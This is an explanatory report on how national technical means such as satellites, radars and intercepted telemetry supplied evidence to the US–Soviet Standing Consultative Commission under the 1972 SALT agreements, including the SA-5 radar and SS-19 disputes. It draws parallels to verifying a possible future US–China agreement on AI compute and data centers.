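# National technical means as evidence for arms control commissions and for a possible AI commission

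## What were the consultative commissions, and what are national technical means?

National technical means are a state's own equipment for watching another state from outside its territory, such as satellites, radars, and stations that intercept radio signals. The phrase entered arms control in 1972, in the first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their long-range nuclear missiles and their defenses against them. A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties to a treaty raise and discuss questions about carrying it out. The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) that same year and raised their doubts about each other's conduct there. The SCC had no inspectors, so each delegation relied on what its own country's equipment had recorded.

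Proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI face a similar difficulty, because each party would want to know what the others were doing inside their data centers. No such agreement exists, nor does a commission to oversee one. Nuclear arms control has a record of real disputes, while the material on AI consists of published measurements, proposals and worked examples.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

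The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defenses against long-range missiles. Each side could keep interceptors at two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers at each. A protocol of July 1974 cut this to one site. The reasoning was that a state facing a good missile defense would build more missiles to get through it, so limiting defenses would remove one reason to build them.

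The Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles for five years. Neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and each could add launchers on modern submarines, up to a ceiling, only if it retired older launchers. The agreement gives no figure for the land-based launchers it froze, and the figure used was an American estimate. In *SALT Compliance*, Connor (1976), a White House aide, sent the national security adviser a Defense Department paper with a count of 1,618 Soviet launchers at the time of signing, including about 90 silos still under construction.

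Launchers were easy to count. A silo is a concrete shaft in open ground that takes many months to build, and an overhead camera can follow the work from the first excavation. Missiles are harder to count because they can be stored in warehouses. So the negotiators froze the number of launchers but didn't limit how many missiles each side could store or how many warheads each missile could carry. Other clauses were harder to check from a distance. The ABM Treaty also banned testing air-defense radars "in an ABM mode", but a photograph of a radar doesn't show what its operators are using it for.

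The two sides preferred countable objects because disputes over inspection had largely confined them to limiting what each could observe from outside. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspection since the start of the nuclear age, arguing that inspectors would be spies. In 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for reconnaissance flights over each other's territory. In the test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963, Moscow offered two or three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted at least seven. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests. In the SALT talks in 1970, the American delegation proposed a ban on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. It made on-site inspection a condition because a missile's nose cone hides the warheads from overhead cameras. The Soviet delegation refused the inspections, and the 1972 agreements contain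 no such ban.

### What each kind of equipment could show

Both agreements let each party use national technical means and forbid the other to interfere with them or use deliberate concealment to defeat monitoring. Neither agreement defines the term, and the vagueness suited both governments. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space for eighteen years when President Carter first publicly admitted it in October 1978.

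Analysts did most of the counting from satellite images. The early American satellites exposed film and dropped it in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule's parachute on the way down, so days or weeks could pass before an analyst saw the pictures. The United States had no satellite that sent its pictures down by radio until it launched one in December 1976. The best cameras of the decade could pick out objects well under a meter across. Analysts could use them to count silos and submarines, measure the width of a silo's opening and follow the construction of a large radar over months. The cameras could not see through clouds or roofs, or in the dark. The examples of concealment that American officials raised in 1975 included covers over the hull sections of unfinished missile submarines, according to the paper in Connor.

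Radars tracked missiles in flight, so they could collect data on them only during tests. The United States operated these radars on land and on ships around the edges of the Soviet Union. Cobra Dane, for example, began operating in 1977 on Shemya, an island near the western end of the Aleutians. It was within range of the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet test warheads came down. Analysts used a radar's measurements of distance, direction and speed to reconstruct a missile's path, and used the echoes to determine the number and rough size of the objects it released.

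The third method was to intercept what Soviet equipment transmitted. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its own performance, called telemetry, to its makers, and a listening post or satellite within range can record them too. Working radars also transmit, and the pattern of their pulses helps analysts identify the type of radar. Identification could be slow. In 1973 the United States detected a signal during Soviet missile tests that resembled that of an air-defense radar, the SA-5. According to Connor, American analysts were not reasonably confident until early 1975 that the SA-5 was the source and that it was tracking the missiles. Besides these three methods, both countries used seismometers to detect underground nuclear explosions and infrared sensors in orbit to detect the heat of a launch.

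Monitoring is the collection and analysis of such information. Verification is a government's judgment, based on that information, about whether the other state is keeping the agreement. Good monitoring can leave verification undecided. For example, a photograph can show that a new shaft exists and how wide it is, but the analyst may still not know whether the shaft will hold a missile or a command post. Governments also know more than they will show, because they protect their sources and methods, the particulars of how they obtained a piece of intelligence, even when they use the result. Later agreements reduced some of these problems with cooperative measures, in which the observed state makes itself easier to monitor, for instance by declaring its forces or displaying them to the other side's satellites.

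### The Standing Consultative Commission

American negotiators proposed a forum for compliance questions in 1969, in the second week of the talks. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), both delegations thought a permanent two-nation body would probably be useful, and they settled its terms early. Those terms became Article XIII of the ABM Treaty. Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, explained the article to senators at a secret hearing. The edited transcript is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

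Under Article XIII the parties were to use the commission to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase allowed one government to raise something odd in its satellite photographs, and the other to explain it, without anyone first alleging a violation. The parties would also supply information that either thought necessary for confidence in compliance, though only "on a voluntary basis", and would discuss cases of unintended interference with national technical means. The mandate also covered procedures for dismantling surplus weapons, changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty, and proposals for further limits. The same commission was responsible for questions arising under the Interim Agreement and, under a memorandum of December 1972, for those arising from a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear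 war.

Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, two executive secretaries and as many advisers as it liked. In 1976 the American commissioner was Sidney Nathan Graybeal and his Soviet counterpart was Brigadier General G. I. Ustinov. The two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could ask for an extra session. Between sessions they wrote to each other through diplomatic channels. The shortest of the first eight sessions lasted a little over two weeks and the longest eleven, according to the dates in the CIA paper. By September 1979 the commission had completed fifteen sessions and was in the middle of its sixteenth.

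The commissioners spent much of that time on practical matters. By June 1974 they had finished two sets of procedures for replacing and dismantling weapons, which took effect the following month. Compliance questions were one of several agenda items, and the SCC had no power to rule on them. The two sides had equal standing, with no neutral chair and no vote, and the American commissioner worked from instructions that the president had approved. If one side found the other's explanation unconvincing, it could keep asking, take the matter to a higher level or reconsider the treaty.

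The commission worked in private. Paragraph 8 of its regulations, which the commissioners signed in May 1973, barred it from publishing its proceedings unless both of them expressly agreed. Buchheim called the SCC a "silent service" and told the senators that privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid, as international exchanges go. He conceded that the rule conflicted with the American preference for openness, but said the executive branch had informed the relevant committees of Congress of any specific understandings reached in Geneva. He thought the commission had "worked rather well", though he was speaking for his own institution. The full account of each compliance question that he supplied to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee was top secret, while the public had a State Department summary from that July.

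Later treaties had their own commissions: the Special Verification Commission for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for the START treaty of 1991, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it expired in February 2026.

### AI chips, data centers and compute

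An agreement on AI would have to deal with different objects. A modern AI model is physically a very large file of numbers. Developers produce those numbers through training, in which they run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers until its outputs improve. Once the model is in use, each answer requires a further, much smaller calculation, called inference. Training a leading model occupies a great many processors working together for weeks or months. Inference for millions of users may also need a great many processors, but the operator can divide the work among several sites.

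Both stages run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that large models require. Operators install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

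The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, gives a sense of scale. It is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as the most advanced one that China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia rates it at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, at a power draw of up to 700 watts. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of these chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, and gets 40 percent of the rated speed out of them:

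100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about thirty times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, which is roughly what more than 50,000 American homes use on average. The facility in this example is hypothetical.

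A missile silo has one military purpose, or at most a few, but a data center can use the same chips to train an AI model one month and serve customers the next. Its users don't have to own it or be in the same country. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. If an AI agreement required each party to report its large facilities, a data center missing from a party's list would be an undeclared site, and finding such sites would be a main task of outside observation.

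### Where US–China contact on AI stands

The United States and China have only a short record of government-to-government talks on AI. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first round took place in September as part of a tariff negotiation. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said it belonged to the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

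Xi's state visit to Washington later that month gave the contact a more lasting form. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements both governments issued afterwards. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue, but the texts otherwise nearly match. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to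 ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The incident channel resembles the Cold War agreement of 1971 on accidental nuclear war, rather than the arms limits of 1972. Under the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other immediately of certain accidents. Each party to such an arrangement reports on itself, so nobody has to catch it exceeding a numerical limit.

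In a speech on 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers the speech, notes that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him applying this rule to "any military decisions" at one point and only to "major military actions" at another. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a broader call from Xi for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed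 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these steps sets a limit that would need verifying. The dialogue obliges the governments to talk, and the channel lets them warn each other. The military understanding comes closest to a restraint, but neither side has given it a definition or a number, and a satellite could not show whether an officer had approved a strike.

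## How did an intelligence finding become a question to the other side?

In the United States, a finding about Soviet weapons passed from intelligence analysts to an interagency group, then to the president, and then to the American commissioner in Geneva. The case of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system whose radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, went through nearly all of these steps. Article VI of the ABM Treaty banned testing such equipment "in an ABM mode" or giving it the ability to counter long-range missiles. Without this article, the Soviet Union could have tried to turn its air defenses into the nationwide missile defense that the treaty banned.

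### Collecting and analyzing the evidence

The intelligence agencies organized themselves for this work within about two months of the signing in Moscow. A Steering Group on Monitoring Strategic Arms Limitations supervised all the monitoring that the agreements required and answered to the director of central intelligence, according to CIA's *Standing Request for Information* (1972). In July its chairman, Lieutenant General Vernon Walters, wrote to the committees that coordinated intelligence on missiles, overhead photography, intercepted signals and atomic energy, and asked them to report any Soviet development that might bear on compliance.

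A working group under Howard Stoertz handled the details. At its meeting on 27 July 1972, it reviewed a draft "baseline report", an inventory of the relevant Soviet forces as of 1 July, when the launcher freeze began. Analysts needed this list to show that a silo was new. The group asked for more figures on test launchers and on the estimated power and antenna size of certain radars. It also reviewed written guidance for photo interpreters. The report was to exclude forecasts, but the group wanted notes on how each Soviet activity related to the agreements, so analysts worked with the treaty text in mind from the beginning.

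The SA-5 finding developed slowly. In April 1974, according to the Defense Department paper in Connor, analysts connected the puzzling signal of the previous year with the flights and reentries of ballistic missiles. A defending radar would need to follow a warhead during reentry, the last part of its flight, when it comes back into the atmosphere. The discovery drew sharp interest, but a confident identification took most of another year.

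Other findings never became questions to the other side. In October and November 1975, an American early-warning satellite registered several events over the Soviet Union that might have been lasers aimed at it, which would have violated the ban on interference. Analysts concluded that the satellite had seen large fires at broken gas pipelines, and the United States never raised the matter.

### Reporting an activity and calling it a violation

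Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that monitoring was the job of the intelligence agencies. Policy officials decided whether an activity was a violation, how to respond, and in which forum. Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's staff for SALT, kept to this rule at the same hearing. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked him whether a missed Soviet deadline for dismantling old launchers was at least a technical breach, McCrory replied that he was not a lawyer and would leave that to others.

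One reason for the rule was that Graybeal thought nobody would trust the CIA's monitoring if the agency came to look like a supporter or an opponent of the agreements. This risk arose in March 1975, when Senator Henry Jackson, a prominent critic of the agreements, was holding hearings on compliance. The National Security Council (1975) minutes for 5 March record a complaint from William Colby, the director of central intelligence. One of Jackson's aides had apparently claimed that the CIA had testified to a Soviet violation in the SA-5 case, and Colby said this was untrue.

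The other reason was that the intelligence could not settle the legal question by itself. In April 1972 the American negotiators had stated what they understood testing "in an ABM mode" to mean. One example was a radar that took measurements on a cooperating target, such as a missile its own side had launched for the test, during reentry. But the statement exempted radars used for range safety (checking whether a test missile strays off course) or instrumentation (measuring the missile's performance). So whether a radar following a missile broke the rule could depend on why its operators had switched it on. Similarly, if an AI agreement restricted what an operator could do with its chips, a photograph of the data center could not by itself show whether the operator was complying.

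Some critics thought this process was too legalistic. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that disputes over technical wording distracted officials from what a series of borderline acts revealed about Soviet intentions. On this view, Soviet negotiators had deliberately refused precise wording where it would have restricted weapons they were about to test. That is a fair description of some of the disputes, but it fits the SA-5 case poorly because the Americans had written the exemption themselves.

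### Deciding to ask

If the analysis pointed to a compliance problem, the results went to a working group set up in early 1973 under the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials that predated the SALT talks. When the working group agreed on a minor matter, its report could go straight to the National Security Council's staff for a presidential decision. The panel itself took up important matters and any on which the group was divided. In either case, the president decided whether to raise the matter and whether to do so in the SCC or through ordinary diplomatic channels. Only a few officials in each department saw the intelligence. The Carter administration renamed the committees but kept the procedure.

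Muskie asked whether the officials had written guidelines for choosing what to raise. Buchheim said the choice was largely ad hoc, and probably should be. He would avoid questions that endangered sources and methods, were trivial, or would tie up more intelligence effort than the subject was worth. Every question also had to relate in some way to the terms of an agreement. He said that simply asking the Soviets what they were doing at some site "would lead to madness".

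Senator John Glenn suspected that an administration that had just spent heavily on selling a treaty to the public would be slow to report problems with it. Graybeal disagreed, saying that an official who believed in the treaty had the most reason to clear up a doubt before it grew. Glenn had no easy way to check, because the interagency group did not show its minutes to Congress. The intelligence committees saw the monitoring reports, but they might never learn that the group had considered a question and dropped it.

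In January 1975 President Ford decided to put several compliance questions to the Soviet Union at a special session of the SCC, the first time the United States had used the commission for that purpose. *National Security Decision Memorandum 283* (Kissinger, 1975) contains the US commissioner's instructions. The released text doesn't mention the SA-5, but the government withheld parts of the memorandum. On three other matters, the text sets out what the commissioner was to say and ask for. He was to tell his Soviet counterpart that the United States was "not accusing" the Soviet Union of a violation and wanted to resolve ambiguous situations, with corrective action if necessary. If the Soviets raised a complaint that his instructions didn't cover, he could listen, ask for details and promise a reply, but he needed new instructions to do anything more.

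This tight control could leave Graybeal with nothing to say. A year earlier, he still had no instructions more than two weeks into a session on dismantling procedures, and two White House aides told Henry Kissinger that this was "something of an embarrassment". The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974) contains both their memo and the orders that finally went out. Graybeal could concede some points at once and others after trying for a while to win them. On a few, he had to consult Washington again if the Soviets had not changed their position after several weeks. The White House also had to clear every substantive statement about the commission's activities.

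### The question about the SA-5 and the Soviet answer

The American side raised the SA-5 in February 1975, late in the special session. It said its information indicated that an SA-5 radar might have been tracking ballistic missiles as they reentered toward the ABM test range near Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. It asked for an explanation at the next regular session.

While the United States waited for the answer, Ford and his advisers discussed what the Soviets might have been doing. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the government now believed the radar had been used as range instrumentation. Colby called the case the "closest thing to a technical violation" the United States had, but acknowledged that instrumentation fell under the American exemption. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, suggested that the crew had probably just turned the radar on whenever something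 flew past, since operators are told to look at every target that comes along. Colby replied that the pattern was more regular than that. Schlesinger still thought it "a true ambiguity", and his deputy, William Clements, said the United States could easily have done something similar.

There were also guilty explanations. The Soviets could have been starting to upgrade the SA-5 to shoot down missiles, or gathering data for a new missile defense or for a system meant to work against both aircraft and missiles. The Defense Department was inclined to be suspicious. According to its paper in Connor, the Soviet Union had other radars for range work that would have caused no alarm, and its ABM radars could measure a missile's path at least as precisely as the SA-5's. But the precision of the ABM radars also makes it harder to explain why the Soviets would have used an SA-5 merely to collect data.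 That left an upgrade as the most worrying explanation, and the State Department found little to support it. Its 1979 summary, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published with the hearing, says that an upgrade would have required much more testing, of a noticeably different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system, and that those changes had not occurred.

The next session ran from March to May 1975. The Ford Presidential Library's *National Security Adviser*, a guide to the council's papers, lists separate presidential instructions for it, dated 26 March. The Soviets replied that they had not tested any air-defense radar in an ABM mode, and indicated that the SA-5 radar had been working as range instrumentation, which the treaty did not limit. By then the activity had apparently stopped, as the United States had not detected it in any missile test since late February.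 In late April the Americans said they assumed both governments now agreed that using an operational air-defense radar to track strategic missiles would be inconsistent with Article VI. Since the tracking had stopped, they were willing to close the matter. The Soviets later said the issue was settled.

The tracking ended after the American question and before the Soviet answer, which suggests that the question had something to do with it. The Defense Department took the halt as a sign that the activity, if not a violation, was a "circumvention" of the treaty. But the United States never established what the tracking was for, and a government with an innocent purpose might also have stopped it to avoid a quarrel, especially if it had other radars that could do the job.

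The American exemption had made the Soviet defense easier. Graybeal said in 1979 that it "may have hurt us". He remembered the Soviets mentioning it, but Buchheim said they had described their conduct in terms that matched the American statement without referring to it. Schlesinger concluded in March 1975 that the United States had to state exactly what it meant in future agreements. Graybeal thought too much precision could backfire. He argued that if the treaty gave numerical limits for testing in an ABM mode, the other side could design a program just outside them, while general language left more room to challenge its conduct.

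After discussions in 1977 and 1978, the Standing Consultative Commission adopted an agreed statement to clarify the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". The commissioners also exchanged matching declarations, recorded in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* and *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*. They agreed that the radars in question would not count as tracking a missile that merely passed through their field of view. If doubts arose about a particular radar, the two sides would consult in the commission again.

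### How the United States hid what it could see

A senior intelligence officer represented the director of central intelligence on the American delegation and advised the commissioner on what he could safely say. Officials in Washington also worded their drafts to protect sources and methods. In the Defense Department's summary of the SA-5 statement, the Americans refer simply to "information" and do not mention an intercepted signal or where they received it. The January 1975 instructions attribute other concerns to "national technical means", a phrase broad enough to hide what kind of equipment was involved. Graybeal cited the SA-5 as proof that the two sides could discuss a sensitive matter without exposing sources and methods.

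Even a carefully worded question could reveal American capabilities. Moscow learned from the question about the SA-5 that the United States could identify one type of radar at work during a missile test deep inside the Soviet Union, though not how. Graybeal warned that the Soviets might use the commission to collect this sort of intelligence, particularly on how well American monitoring was working. He expected discussions of telemetry to be the most dangerous, because the United States could reveal what it was already receiving by explaining what it needed to receive.

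Secrecy also caused problems at home. The Defense Department conceded that keeping the facts to a small circle may have encouraged rumors and distorted accounts, and that the policy was "somewhat self-defeating" in that respect. It wrote its paper for Congress partly to repair the damage, and the paper discloses that the evidence was a radar signal. Ford noted that it "may answer responsible critics". Most of what Colby told Ford about the radar that March is still blacked out in the released minutes.

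### Graybeal's defense of secrecy

Graybeal told the senators that he knew of no case in which protecting sources and methods had prevented the United States from raising a compliance issue, explaining it and defending its position. He said that if American security was at stake, the government could always show the photographs, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis, but that it had not needed to so far.

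Graybeal also thought that secrecy discouraged cheating. A Soviet official planning a violation would have to allow for some risk of discovery, but couldn't estimate that risk without knowing what American equipment could detect. Cheating would also probably delay a weapons program and make it more expensive, and a weapon that couldn't be tested in the best way would be less reliable. The official would have to weigh these drawbacks and the political consequences of exposure against the military gain. Graybeal called Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents available. He recognized that the public also needed confidence in the monitoring, but when the two aims conflicted he put protecting sources first.

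Graybeal was hardly a neutral witness. He had spent fourteen years at the CIA before moving to arms control, served as commissioner from 1973 to 1976, and then returned to the agency to direct its Office of Strategic Research. By the time of the hearing he had left the government, and he stressed that he spoke only for himself, from public information and his memory of classified facts. His first claim concerns whether the United States could raise an issue at all, and barely addresses how long that took. More than a year passed between the first SA-5 signals and the question in Geneva. Graybeal said there were good reasons for the delay, chiefly the need to get the facts right, but the published transcript omits part of his explanation.

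The claim about deterrence is harder to check because there is no record of cheating that never happened or was never detected. The SA-5 case supports the claim only partly. The radar crews continued their activity, whatever it was, for more than a year despite uncertainty about American monitoring. They stopped around the time their government learned that the Americans had noticed.

### What is known of the Soviet procedure

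Little is known about how the Soviet government prepared its questions and answers, and most of it comes from the Americans who dealt with its delegation. General Ustinov had a diplomat, Viktor Karpov, as his deputy, and other officers attended some of the meetings. Like Graybeal, Ustinov acted on instructions. The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record that Karpov telephoned Graybeal at 10:30 p.m. on 18 June to say that word had just come from Moscow. At 11 p.m. Ustinov read out his government's proposed wording for a clause on dismantling submarines. After Graybeal accepted it with small changes, Ustinov said he had a second instruction, to initial the finished documents. The commissioners initialled them in the small hours, in time for that summer's summit meeting, and agreed not to tell the press what time they had met.

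Compliance questions seem to have gone to the top leadership in Moscow as well. Graybeal recalled that his counterpart took them extremely seriously and often asked to handle the most sensitive ones in a very small meeting, where the two sides still exchanged formal statements. The Soviet commissioner hinted that the answers came from the "highest level", which Graybeal took to mean Brezhnev and the Politburo, though he said he was no expert on the Soviet government. Stoertz, by then the national intelligence officer for strategic affairs, told the senators that a very small circle in Moscow decided on both weapons programs and arms negotiations. He judged that the Soviet commissioner had needed the leadership's permission to admit that his country was behind on its dismantling.

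The Soviet side also insisted on roughly equal numbers of complaints, according to Buchheim. When Soviet conduct began to dominate the agenda, he said, it would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal believed this was partly why it had raised the condition of 177 abandoned American missile launchers. Many of them were privately owned by then, and a Soviet official could have driven out to look at them.

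## Which disputes did this evidence settle, and which did it not?

By September 1979 the United States had questioned Soviet conduct under the 1972 agreements on eight subjects, and the Soviet Union had questioned American conduct on six. The State Department summary that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing lists them all. Most began with something that one government had observed from outside the other's territory, and most, like the SA-5 question, ended without a public quarrel. This record is the best evidence for the view that the commission worked because each side could observe the other's conduct for itself. But American equipment also detected the missiles and the radar behind the worst disputes, one of which lasted six years and another of which ended a treaty.

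### Extra silos and overdue launchers

In 1973 the United States found unfamiliar new silos at several Soviet missile bases. The Heritage Foundation reported that there were about 150, with the doors and suspension equipment of missile silos. If they were for missiles, they would have broken the freeze on new launchers and added almost a tenth to the Soviet land-based force. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control posts. The two sides discussed the matter through 1975 and 1976 while American analysts collected more intelligence, and in early 1977 the United States concluded that the explanation was true and closed the question. Even the Heritage Foundation, which generally distrusted Soviet conduct, found it implausible that Moscow would have tried to install 150 illegal missiles in plain view. It still worried that crews could convert the silos to hold missiles with little warning.

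Another group of cases concerned old launchers that the Soviet Union had to give up. The Interim Agreement allowed it up to 950 launchers on submarines, but every one above 740 had to replace an older launcher. Under the SCC's procedures of July 1974, dismantling of the older launcher had to start when the new submarine left port for sea trials and finish within four months. The procedures were meant to ensure that restoring an old site would take longer than building a new one.

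At the start of every session each side declared what it had dismantled, and American analysts wrote down beforehand what they expected to hear. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to declare 6 launchers, but the Soviets declared 23. The CIA's McCrory told the senators that the analysts had noted one submarine that might already have gone on trials, but they had plainly undercounted. They checked the higher figure and found it correct. The Soviets were within the rules because they had already begun to dismantle 34 old launchers.

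The Soviet declaration was more accurate than the American estimate, even though a higher number required the Soviet Union to scrap more launchers. The declaration also gave the analysts specific claims to check. Confirming that a particular submarine has sailed is easier than noticing every sailing without being told, so a declaration that the other side can check is useful even when nobody is cheating.

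The following year the Soviets did fall behind. By early 1976 they were due to have dismantled 51 launchers, and 41 were unfinished. The United States had noticed and was preparing to object when the Soviets admitted the delay, citing technical reasons. They predicted that they would finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until they had. According to the State Department, they met that date and complied with the demand. Jack Anderson wrote in a newspaper column, which the committee's chairman read into the record, that American intelligence had found the work incomplete until October. The published transcript does not resolve the conflict, and Graybeal said only that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule". The accounts may differ over what counted as finished, because the State Department was satisfied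 once a launcher could no longer fire a missile or return to service quickly. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed.

### Covers over silos

Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint real and legitimate. It concerned the shelters that crews put over the silos of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Since 1962 crews had used small shelters to keep the weather off while they worked. In 1973 they began to use prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier type. Four to twelve of these stood at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets argued that the shelters could amount to deliberate concealment.

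The United States replied that the shelters were only for bad weather, but in early 1977 it reduced their size by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller ones still interfered with verification. In November 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to distinguish silos for the Minuteman II, which had one warhead, from silos for the Minuteman III, which had several. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The SALT II treaty, signed that June, included an understanding that neither side would use shelters that impeded verification.

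In early 1977 the United States also saw a large net over a Soviet test silo under conversion. The Interim Agreement limited how much a silo could be enlarged, and the Americans argued that a cover could prevent them from checking. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to this work, but later removed the net.

Neither government ever conceded that its covers broke a rule. Each could see the other's cover, and the complaining side didn't have to prove that anything improper was underneath. The covers were also easy to remove. The Americans would have found it awkward to object to the net while insisting on their own shelters. Before they reduced the shelters in 1977, they obtained explicit Soviet confirmation that the rule applied to both sides.

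### Questions that needed an answer from the owner

Some objects were easy to detect, but it was hard to tell whether a treaty allowed them. In October 1975 the Soviets installed a missile-defense radar in their impact area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars only at existing test ranges or ones both sides had agreed to. The Americans had given the Soviets a list of existing ranges in 1972 that left out Kamchatka. The Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it, saying that national technical means guarded against misunderstandings. But an older radar of the same general kind was already on Kamchatka, so the Soviets could claim that it had been a test range all along. The United States accepted this, and the Soviets confirmed that they had only one other range, at Sary Shagan.

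The United States also had to answer Soviet questions. When the Soviets questioned how it had dismantled an unfinished missile-defense site at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, it showed them photographs of the site from before and after the work. In 1978 they asked whether new American radars in Massachusetts and California could support a nationwide missile defense. The United States said the radars were for early warning, and it gave the Soviets technical data, much of it already public.

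### The SS-19 and the meaning of "heavy"

The United States easily found the SS-19, a Soviet missile that first flew in April 1973. The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, to limit the number of very large Soviet missiles. But it did not define "heavy". American negotiators had proposed a limit on volume and failed to get it. On the day of the signing they announced that the United States would treat any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one as heavy, and the Soviets said they did not agree.

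The largest light missile at the time was the SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic meters. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SS-19, which replaced it in many silos, had a volume of about 100 cubic meters, an increase of about 45 percent. The foundation's later report, *SALT I Revisited* (1979), put the increase at more than 60 percent. Either increase made the SS-19 a heavy missile by the American standard, which the Soviets had never accepted.

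The agreement did limit changes to silos, which satellites could measure. Silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the United States did not find that the Soviets had exceeded this. But the limit was loose, because a silo that is 15 percent wider has about a third more volume, and one that is also 15 percent deeper has about 50 percent more. Henry Kissinger had assured Congress in 1972 that the silo limit would reinforce the ban on conversion. Graybeal told the senators that the limit was meant to keep the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, out of an SS-11 silo, and that nobody should have dreamed it would solve the SS-19 problem.

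The United States raised the SS-19 in early 1975, nearly two years after the missile's first test. McCrory said that analysts had needed time to work out its volume, and Graybeal said that officials had also disagreed about how to approach the problem. With better intelligence, the United States would have raised the question sooner, but the commissioners would still have had no rule for answering it. The commissioners soon left the matter to the SALT II negotiators, who separated light missiles from heavy ones by launch weight and by throw-weight, the weight that a missile can deliver toward its target. The negotiators set the upper limit for light missiles at the SS-19, making it the heaviest missile in that category.

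Senator Glenn suspected the same mistake was happening again. The two sides had agreed on the SS-19 as the boundary, but the Soviets had not confirmed what it weighed. The United States had announced that its own new light missile would stay within 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, and the Soviets had said nothing. Graybeal warned the senators not to take the Soviets' silence for agreement.

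### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty was much clearer about early-warning radars, which watch for approaching missiles. Article VI allowed new ones only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could guide a defense of the whole country. Such radars also took years to build, so a ban on them would give each side advance warning that the other was preparing a nationwide defense.

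In July 1983 an American satellite detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border, the one with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The building was nearly 500 feet long, yet construction had been under way for several years before it was detected. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and the long northern nights.

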